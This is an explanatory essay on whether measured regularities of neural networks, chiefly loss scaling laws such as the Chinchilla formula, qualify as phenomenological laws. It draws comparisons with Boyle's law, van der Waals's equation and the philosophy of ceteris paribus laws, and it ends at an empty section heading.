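# Scaling laws and other measured regularities of neural networks as candidate phenomenological laws

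## What is a phenomenological law, and how could a network obey one?

A phenomenological law is a quantitative relation that people establish by measurement and can use without knowing the mechanism behind it. In the standard example, Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Robert Boyle published the law in 1662, and engineers and chemists relied on it for nearly two centuries before the kinetic theory of gases explained it by the motion of molecules.

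Trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, show similar regularities. Their average error falls along a smooth curve as they grow, many kinds of classifiers develop a common internal geometry, and a network's stated confidence often matches its accuracy. Some researchers see these findings as the beginnings of a physics of learning, while others doubt that they should be called laws. The answer matters because a law would let a developer or a regulator predict what a network will do before anyone builds it.

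### The quantities in play

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions of them. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and, after each batch, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

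The usual score is cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over text that the developer held back from training. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30; at 0.2, the loss would be 1.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. No model reaches zero on real text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

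Developers next post-train the model, using fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning to shape how it acts, for instance whether it answers or refuses a request. They then test it on downstream tasks, such as exam questions, that they did not directly train it on. People care about how the model acts and how well it does these tasks, rather than about its loss. Whether the loss predicts either of these is a separate question from whether the loss itself follows a law.

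A power law is a relation of the form *y* = *A x*^(−α). On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −α. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in *x* multiplies *y* by about 0.79, and halving *y* requires increasing *x* by a factor of 1,024. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a performance measure as a function of model size, data or compute. The best-known scaling laws for loss are power laws with a constant floor added.

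### Laws with exceptions

The word "law" suggests something without exceptions, but measured regularities nearly always have them. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that phenomenological laws can be true of the concrete situations they describe, while the fundamental laws of theory explain a great deal but are false as literal descriptions of real objects. Even modest textbook rules have exceptions. One of her examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), is Snell's law, which describes how light bends at the boundary between two media. It holds only for media with the same optical properties in every direction. Most media do not meet this condition, so the law is false unless it is restricted to the few cases that do.

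A law with such a restriction is a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The restriction may require other factors to stay constant, as in the law that a gas expands in proportion to its temperature so long as the pressure does not change. It may instead require disturbing factors to be absent, as in the law that planets move in ellipses provided that no appreciable force except the sun's pull acts on them. Claims about networks carry both kinds of restriction. For example, "a bigger model has a lower loss" assumes that the training data stay the same and that the learning rate is not badly chosen.

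Hedges of this sort risk making a law trivial, an objection that Earman and Roberts (1999) press hard in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*. For example, it is false that a product's price always rises when demand for it rises and supply stays constant. A natural disaster or an outbreak of irrationality can prevent the rise, and no finite list covers everything that might. But if we add "unless something interferes", the rule may amount only to the claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

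Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey had offered a way out in 1995. On their account, whoever asserts a hedged law promises that each exception has an explanation, and that the explaining fact also accounts for something besides the exception. Earman and Roberts reply with the "law" that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why and also explains some of its thermal properties, so the absurd law passes. The claim that, ceteris paribus, models with short names have low loss could pass in the same way, because the proposal does not require the property named in a law to have anything to do with the behaviour it predicts.

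Marc Lange, another philosopher of science, holds that practitioners share an understanding of what counts as interference, which they need not and cannot write out in full. They know, for example, not to apply the law of thermal expansion to a metal bar while someone hammers on its ends. Lange contrasts this with a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds an excuse after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays." Earman and Roberts object that a whole scientific community could quietly revise its idea of interference as awkward data came in, and that only stating the law's content before the test rules this out. Their worry applies to machine learning, where a researcher can nearly always blame a failed extrapolation on a badly tuned run.

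Earman and Roberts still see scientific value in generalisations outside fundamental physics. They call Boyle's law false because it rests on idealisations, but add that it is close enough for most uses with some gases over some ranges of pressure and temperature. They class the laws of thermodynamics as "near-laws", which are approximately true in almost all intended applications, with "approximately" and "almost all" both given a precise sense. Statistical mechanics, the theory of large collections of molecules, makes "almost all" precise by measuring how rare the exceptional arrangements of molecules are. Where such precision is lacking, they think science can often make do with a plain statistical claim, such as that two quantities are correlated in a given population once we control for certain others. Much of what people know about networks may be knowledge of this kind.

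James Woodward, working partly with Christopher Hitchcock, shifted attention from exceptions to manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a relation *Y* = *f*(*X*) invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on *X*, that is, sets *X* to a new value in a way that affects other things only through *X*. The relation must hold for at least two values of *X*. A gas law meets this minimum if it is true of a gas at 30 °C and would still be true if an experimenter heated the gas to 40 °C. A relation that survives a wider range of interventions is more invariant. Lange objects that the minimum is too low to separate laws from accidents, but it does rule out the conducting spheres, because carving a wooden cube into a ball does not make it conduct.

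### What the gas laws achieve

An equation of state relates the few variables that fix a system's condition at equilibrium, when its measurable properties have stopped changing. For one mole of an ideal gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, it reads

*pV* = *RT*

where *p* is pressure, *V* volume, *T* absolute temperature in kelvin, and *R* is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin for every gas. Put a mole at 300 K into 25 litres (0.025 cubic metres) and the pressure comes to 8.314 × 300 / 0.025, or about 99,800 pascals, a little under one atmosphere. Halve the volume at the same temperature and the pressure doubles. Then heat the gas to 360 K and it reaches about 239,000 pascals. An experimenter who heats first and compresses afterwards ends at the same figure, because pressure, volume and temperature are state variables: they describe the present condition of the gas, whatever path led to it.

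The ideal law treats molecules as points that interact only by contact. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, and in 1873 Johannes van der Waals added a constant for each effect:

(*p* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*

The constant *b* is the volume that the molecules make unavailable to one another, and *a* measures their attraction, which reduces the pressure on the walls. For one mole of carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.64 bar litre² and *b* is about 0.043 litres. At 300 K in 25 litres, the correction changes the pressure by less than half a percent. At 320 K in a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives 106 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 70 bar, which is close to the actual pressure.

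The corrected equation also describes condensation, which the ideal law cannot. At any fixed temperature the ideal pressure *RT*/*V* falls smoothly as the volume grows, so an ideal gas never turns to liquid. Van der Waals's curve does the same at high temperatures, but below a critical temperature it has a wiggle, where the pressure falls, rises, then falls again as the volume grows. A uniform fluid is unstable on the rising stretch, because a slight compression would lower its pressure and lead to further compression. In 1875 James Clerk Maxwell replaced the wiggle with a horizontal line, drawn at the pressure that leaves equal areas of the wiggle above and below it. At that pressure liquid and vapour have the same free energy per mole, so neither tends to turn into the other, and the two ends of the line give the volumes at which they coexist.

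For carbon dioxide just above 0 °C, this construction predicts condensation at about 48 bar, more than a third above the measured value of about 35 bar. Two constants are therefore enough to show that the gas must condense and at roughly what pressure.

In 1880 van der Waals drew a further consequence. Every fluid has a critical point, at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Divide each variable by its value there, and *a* and *b* drop out:

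(*p*ᵣ + 3/*V*ᵣ²)(3*V*ᵣ − 1) = 8*T*ᵣ

The subscript marks the rescaled quantities. If this is right, all fluids obey a single equation. The law of corresponding states is the broader claim that different fluids fall on one curve after rescaling, whether or not it is the curve van der Waals's equation gives. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapour densities of eight substances, including argon and methane, and found that they lay very nearly on one curve, though not the one van der Waals's equation predicts. That equation makes the ratio *pV*/*RT* equal to 0.375 at the critical point of every fluid, but the measured ratio is near 0.29 for simple fluids and about 0.23 for water, whose molecules are strongly polar.

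### Five tests

The gas laws earned their standing in several separate ways, and each gives a test for a candidate law of networks.

1. A few variables suffice, whatever the history. Any two of pressure, volume and temperature fix the third for a given amount of gas. By contrast, field and temperature do not fix the magnetisation of a piece of iron, which depends also on the fields it met earlier. A network has plenty of history that might matter, including the order of its training data, the schedule of learning rates and the random numbers it started from.

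2. The form holds across systems. Carbon dioxide and argon need different values of *a* and *b*, which is no defect so long as one equation serves for both. Corresponding states is the stronger version, in which rescaling absorbs even the constants.

3. It predicts in advance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used corresponding states to estimate that helium's critical temperature lay near 5 K, before he first liquefied it in 1908. Since physicists commonly set *a* and *b* from the measured critical temperature and pressure, agreement at that point proves little; the 48 bar for condensation is a real prediction, and a partial failure.

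4. It gives the right answer under intervention. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down brings no storm. Records of released models have the same weakness. The larger ones tend also to be newer, with more data and better tuning behind them, so a line drawn through them does not isolate the effect of size.

5. Its limits are known. The ratios *b*/*V* and *a*/(*RTV*) measure how far a gas is from ideal. For the mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres both are under 1 percent; in a quarter of a litre they are about 17 and 55 percent. Anyone can compute them before measuring the pressure, which is why a hedge of this kind escapes Earman and Roberts's charge of triviality.

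A good curve fit alone passes none of these tests. Suppose a quantity follows *y* = 2 + 10/√*x*, and a researcher measures it between *x* = 100 and *x* = 1,000. A pure power law through the two end points stays within about 3 percent of the true values over that range and looks nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Extended to *x* = 1,000,000, the power law gives 1.07, but the true value is 2.01, and the true curve never falls below 2.

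More data in the same range would help to choose between the two formulas but would not fill the other gaps. If every run used the same training recipe, the fit cannot show whether the recipe matters. If every run came from one family of models, we don't know whether the relation holds for other families. If the runs were not designed as a controlled experiment, the fit cannot separate causes from factors that happened to vary with them. And the relation does not necessarily break down where the measurements stop.

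### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for lawfulness in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is already taking shape and will resemble physics in being mathematical, concerned with how training unfolds, and aimed at coarse totals and averages. Their evidence comes from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. They see complexity as the obstacle, not a lack of access to the network. The fourth test is easier to apply here than in most sciences, because experimenters can record every parameter at every step and rerun the training with a single thing changed.

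One claim is that the quantities in deep learning that follow empirical laws most closely are typically aggregates over many parameters and samples, as the loss is. Gas pressure is likewise the summed effect of many molecules. Averaging can explain why repeated measurements agree, but it does not explain the simple dependence on two or three variables that makes the regularity a law.

One of their examples, the plateau in a network's sharpness during training, does well on the tests. Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss, regarded as a surface over all possible parameter settings. When researchers train a typical network by gradient descent on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This value arises because, in a direction with curvature λ, a step multiplies the distance from the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley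 by 1 − ηλ, so once λ exceeds 2/η each step overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.01 should therefore give a plateau near 200, and one of 0.02 a plateau near 100. The experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce show this pattern in three network designs on a standard set of small images, and changing the learning rate moves the plateau as the formula predicts. The stated conditions are narrow, though, because developers ordinarily train on small random batches, and the plateau doesn't measure how good the finished network will be.

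Simon and colleagues support their larger thesis with examples from history. They note that Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm all found regularities by measurement that others explained only later, and infer that deep learning will probably keep yielding such laws as it matures. The argument has some force, but its examples are all successes. The Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of the planets also began as a measured regularity. It fitted Uranus, which was discovered after the rule was published, but failed badly for Neptune. Simon and colleagues also warn that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple and general law, "or at least don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity". Corresponding states is an example of a law that does appear when measurements are plotted against the right quantities.

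They also ask for more than a phenomenological law is required to provide. Of the seven qualities they want learning mechanics to have, "predictive" and "humble" (explicit about where the theory breaks down) closely match the third and fifth tests. "Fundamental" goes further because it requires the theory to start from a first-principles description of training. One can accept that networks obey measured laws and still doubt that anyone will derive those laws from first principles.

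*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists who use machine learning, is more cautious about scaling laws, the best-known candidate. It calls their existence a remarkably consistent empirical finding but puts "laws" in quotation marks, partly because physical laws are supported by centuries of precise experiments. The exponents of scaling laws are also not necessarily universal. They can change with how researchers prepare the data and whether the network substantially changes its internal features during training. Even the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that allowed too few alternatives. The review still treats the general pattern as important for choices about data, design and compute.

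The newness of these laws is the weaker part of this complaint, since the same objection would have applied to Boyle's law in 1670. Exponents that differ from case to case don't rule the laws out either, since the van der Waals constants *a* and *b* differ from gas to gas. But a chemist who has measured *a* and *b* for carbon dioxide can use them at other pressures and temperatures with a known error, whereas a researcher who changes the data preparation may have to fit the exponent again.

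## How well does the scaling law for loss hold?

The scaling law that researchers use most often for language models gives the pretraining loss as a function of two quantities, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. The formula assumes that no training data is repeated.

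Before rounding, the fitted constants were *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92 nats per token. About 88 percent of that is *E*, which training cannot remove.

Developers use the formula mainly to divide a budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and for a fixed *C* a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

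α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At the best split, making the model 1 percent larger would save exactly as much loss as the matching cut in tokens would cost. Solving for *N* and *D* gives two power laws:

*N*opt = *G*(*C*/6)^*a* and *D*opt = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(1−*a*)

where *a* = β/(α + β) and *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)). Along this line the excess over *E* shrinks as *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above that exponent is −0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the excess.

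For the example's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations, the constants give a best split of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Using that split instead of one with 70 billion parameters lowers the computed loss by only 0.003 nats. Because the loss changes so little near the best split, a set of training runs can determine the loss quite well and still leave the best split uncertain. Much of the controversy over scaling laws has been about the split.

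### From Baidu to GPT-4

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs reduced the error but did not appear to change the exponent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended the pattern to model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For a given number of parameters, the network's width and depth had little effect on loss over a wide range.

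OpenAI then relied on such a curve for a very expensive run, the training of GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast the final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The actual loss, measured on internal code kept out of the training data, was very close to the forecast. This is still among the most impressive forecasts in the field, but the report omits the model's size and the number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company can check the law or reuse it. We also can't infer from one published success how often such forecasts fail.

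### The dispute over how to divide compute

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Developers had been following the earlier advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

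Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent *a* in three ways. They took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Fitting the full formula gave 0.46. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.97, about 0.05 above Chinchilla's.

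They attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule, ending at about 130 billion tokens, and had taken the losses for shorter training from the middle of those runs. A model stopped midway has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked worse than it is. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still gives much the same account.

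Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation by repeating the older experiment. With Kaplan's batch size, warm-up and way of counting parameters, they recovered an exponent close to his 0.88. (The recommendation of 5.5 times comes from a lower figure, about 0.73, which Kaplan's team reached after correcting for batch size.) They then changed one choice at a time and ended near 0.5. The difference came mainly from how parameters were counted, the length of the warm-up, and the failure to tune the optimiser separately for each model size. The learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent.

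Each of these choices distorts small models more than large ones. During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate climbs from near zero. In Kaplan's set-up, this lasted 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 10 million parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only 200 million tokens, or about 380 updates at Kaplan's batch size of about half a million tokens, so it is still in warm-up at that point. On small compute budgets, only a very small model could train long enough to do well, which made the best model size seem to start lower and grow faster with budget than it really does.

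The way parameters are counted has an effect in the same direction. A language model's embedding table holds a row of numbers for each item in its vocabulary. In a 12-layer model of width 768 with 50,000 items, the table accounts for nearly a third of all parameters, but in GPT-3 it accounts for less than half a percent. Leaving it out therefore lowers the parameter count by a much larger fraction in small models than in large ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to this exclusion combined with the small scale of Kaplan's runs.

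The outcome of the dispute therefore supports the law, since the two teams with contradictory results were measuring much the same thing, one of them with a bias that others could identify and remove. Resolving the dispute took four years, however, and in the meantime several companies built models that were much too large for their data.

### How far a refit moves the constants

Two of the methods in Hoffmann's paper recommended 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula recommended far more. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI. They lacked the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published scatter plot, reading each loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula to the remaining 240.

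| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406 | 482 (125) |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best split of 5.88 × 10²³ operations | 41 billion, 2.4 trillion | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter at that split | 59 | 18 |

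The last three rows follow from the constants above them. Besiroglu and colleagues put the original recommendation at about 70 tokens per parameter and their own at about 20. Their figure agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Two mistakes affected the old numbers. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before finding the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. This second mistake also produced an interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

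*B* rose fivefold in the refit, but β rose too, and the two changes largely cancel over the range of the data. The predicted loss for Chinchilla changes by only 0.05 nats. The change in *E* matters more for extrapolation. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.80 with the best split between model size and data. The refit puts *E*, the lowest loss the law allows, at 1.82, so if the refit is right, no model of any size trained on this data could reach 1.80.

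### Only the best-tuned runs obey the law

Many researchers have concluded from such troubles that models below about 100 million parameters are too small to reveal a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that these models obey the law and that researchers have not tuned the models' hyperparameters well enough to see it. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up.

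The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters on educational web text, for up to 32 tokens per parameter. At each size they tried more than 800 random combinations of seven hyperparameters. They fitted the formula to the best loss for each combination of model size and token budget. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions along the way, and kept models of 268 million parameters for the final test.

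Whether a law appeared, and how well it extrapolated, depended on how many combinations were searched at each model size. With 4, no law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. In the full experiment, the mean squared error at 268 million parameters was 0.00002, a typical miss of about 0.0045 bits per character. Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the test error by 98 percent, but a law was already recognisable without this.

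Four attempts are too few. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so four draws would all miss that band 72 percent of the time. Sixteen draws would all miss it 27 percent of the time, and 64 almost never. At 134 million parameters, 28.1 percent of combinations fell within the band. Giving every model size the same small search will therefore overstate the loss of the small models most. In a straight-line fit through four equally spaced sizes on logarithmic axes, overstating the smallest model's loss by 2 percent lowers the forecast by 1 percent one step beyond the data and by 3.4 percent five steps beyond.

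*L*(*N*, *D*) is therefore the lowest loss that a given recipe can reach with *N* parameters and *D* tokens. It resembles Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines more than it resembles *pV* = *RT*, because the loss of a real run can be higher by any amount. But Carnot's limit holds for engines of every design, whereas a better architecture or training method can reach a loss below *L*(*N*, *D*).

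A law about the best achievable loss is especially open to Earman and Roberts's worry about excuses made after the fact. Lourie and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They show that close to the best settings, the losses from a random search follow a characteristic distribution, which can be fitted at a single model size. If the losses do not approach that distribution, the search has probably missed the optimum. This check does not use the scaling law, so a researcher can decide whether a run counts before seeing whether it agrees with the law. Hundreds of trials would be too expensive at the largest sizes, but sensitivity to the settings falls as models grow, which suggests that large models need fewer.

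Even with good tuning, long extrapolations are unreliable. When the team estimated the law repeatedly from separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of *E* varied widely. The same problem arose when they compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network. If each design had its own *E*, the one called post-norm appeared to become better at sizes beyond any they had tested. If both shared one *E*, the other, pre-norm, remained better. The team could not tell from the runs which assumption was right, and preferred pre-norm partly because it performed better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune.

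### What shifts the constants

Data quality changes the exponents as well as the level of the loss. Bi and colleagues, in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.45 on an early version of their training text, 0.52 on an improved version, and 0.58 on a public dataset they considered better still. With a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be 22 times larger under the first exponent and 55 times larger under the last. The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for certain datasets. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, it is also optimal only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models far past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

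Repetition breaks the assumption that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), repaired the formula by replacing *D* with an effective amount of data,

*D*eff = *U*[1 + *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* came out at about 15.4. Four passes over the data are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, which is a small loss. But the total can never exceed 16.4 times *U*, however long the training goes on. The repair works at the price of another variable and another fitted constant.

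Architecture can add variables too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so *N* could mean either the total number of parameters or the number each token uses. Hoffmann and colleagues describe earlier work that modelled the loss of such networks as a function of model size and the number of experts.

Tuning also complicates comparisons of optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. Researchers at Moonshot AI reported in *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that an optimiser called Muon reached a given loss with about half the compute that the standard AdamW needed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals and found that the advantage of the best alternatives shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2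 billion. If that is right, some reported changes in the scaling law are due to differences in tuning effort. Simon and colleagues nonetheless cite recent work suggesting that the exponents depend on the optimiser as well as the data.

### Is it really a power law?

There has been reason to doubt the formula from the start. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of best model size against compute, which a power law would make straight on logarithmic axes, bends slightly downward at high compute. The outliers in the Besiroglu refit were models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute. Lourie and colleagues dropped their two shortest token budgets because the formula fitted them badly.

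One possible cause is the plus sign between the size and data terms, which implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative in which size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's original formula. On a collection of training runs called Farseer, the two formulas fit about equally well, with an *R*² of 0.995 for Hoffmann's and 0.998 for the alternative. Beyond the fitted range of model sizes, however, the alternative cut the error from 1.48 to 0.47, and beyond the fitted range of data it cut the error from 1.98 to 0.88. At the farthest points it cut the error only from 2.46 to 2.32, but when the formulas were fitted to a different selection of the runs, it cut the error there from 9.82 to 1.57.

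These results suggest that the additive formula is not exact, and they show that a high *R*² is weak evidence for a formula. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when many different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the idea to scaling laws. The method of fixed compute budgets has a related weakness. Hoffmann's team found the minimum of each curve by fitting a parabola, which is symmetric, but their formula gives an asymmetric curve whenever α and β differ. Czech and colleagues (2026) examine the resulting bias in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*.

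### The five tests

*N* and *D* determine the loss only when everything else has been optimised. The effect that Hoffmann's team identified in Kaplan's runs shows that loss can also depend on training history. Two models with equal *N* and *D* can differ in loss because one had finished lowering its learning rate and the other had not. The state of a gas at equilibrium, by contrast, does not depend on how the gas got there. On the tuned frontier this dependence largely disappears, because only the best run for each *N* and *D* counts. The law therefore passes the test of sufficiency there, for one recipe and one supply of fresh data.

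The form of the scaling law generalizes much better than its constants. Researchers have found similar curves for images, speech and other kinds of data, and across a wide range of sizes. But the constants depend on the particular combination of data and method, and *E* even depends on how the text is divided into tokens, since it is a loss per token. A developer who changes the training text generally has to measure the constants again. Work on scaling collapse addresses whether some rescaling can absorb these differences, as the principle of corresponding states does for fluids.

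The law has its best record in predicting loss before a model is trained. Chinchilla, GPT-4 and the 268-million-parameter models all had losses close to what their builders expected. But most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't remove, so near Chinchilla's scale, lowering the total loss by 1 percent takes roughly twice the compute, on either set of constants. A forecast that misses the loss by 1 percent is therefore off by about a factor of two in compute. A good forecast of the loss also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of any particular ability.

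The law also holds under intervention, which gives it stronger support than most regularities found by comparing released products. Hoffmann's team chose the size and token count of each run, and Lourie's team drew the hyperparameters at random. Building Chinchilla was also an intervention, since it reduced the number of parameters and increased the amount of data at a fixed compute budget. The evidence covers changes to *N* and *D*, but not changes to the kind of data or the optimiser, which can alter the relation itself.

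The scaling law's weakest point is that its limits are poorly known. Researchers can recognise beforehand some conditions in which it is unreliable, such as very few tokens per parameter, heavy repetition or a search that has not converged. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their power laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and concluded that the trends must fail by then, but the calculation did not identify what would cause the failure. Developers have no measure comparable to the ratio *b*/*V* for a gas with which to judge how far beyond the fitted runs the formula will stay accurate. Any long extrapolation also depends on the estimate of *E*, which becomes reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten.

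## Why is the loss a power law?

The fitted law does not explain its exponents, so a developer cannot use it to work out what would make the curve steeper or where it will flatten. A derivation could answer both questions. If the exponent follows from some measurable property of the training text, training on a different text should change the exponent by a known amount, and the law should stop holding where that property does. Theorists have proposed several derivations, which disagree about what a larger network does better than a smaller one.

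### A finer map of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as approximation. Take a smooth function of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, and cut the space of inputs into *N* small cubes of side *s*. Then *N* = *s*^(−*d*). If the network fits a separate linear function in each cube, its error there grows as *s*², and its squared error as *s*⁴. The loss therefore falls as

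*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

The linear case is the relevant one because networks of ReLU units, a common type, compute functions made of linear pieces. Cross-entropy loss has the same exponent once we subtract its minimum possible value.

The *d* in this formula is the dimension of the data manifold, a surface that the data lie close to. It is much smaller than the number of pixels or words in the input, because real images, for example, vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixels would allow. If *d* is 8, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the side of every cube takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16. A higher dimension makes the curve flatter and extends it over a wider range of *N*, because even a large increase in *N* barely changes the resolution. The power law ends when the loss reaches the floor set by randomness in the data, or when the network has grown too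 large for its dataset and begins to overfit.

To avoid circularity, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure *d* separately. They took the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio of these distances tends to be closer to 1 when the dimension is higher. When they trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured dimension agreed closely with 4/α, where α is the exponent for model size.

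The agreement did not extend to language models. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/*d* is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with simple structure is easier to approximate. If the data split into independent parts, for example, only the part with the highest dimension matters. The theory is then consistent with the language results, but it predicts little about them, since any exponent above about 0.044 satisfies the bound. The exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann's team later fitted, with a floor included, also satisfies it, though it implies a dimension of only 12.

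*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two cases that arise when one resource is scarce and the other plentiful. Adding more of the scarce resource reduces the loss as a power law whose exponent depends on the data. Adding more of the plentiful one brings the loss toward a limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, regardless of the data. Only the data-dependent exponents need a special explanation.

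### Strong patterns first

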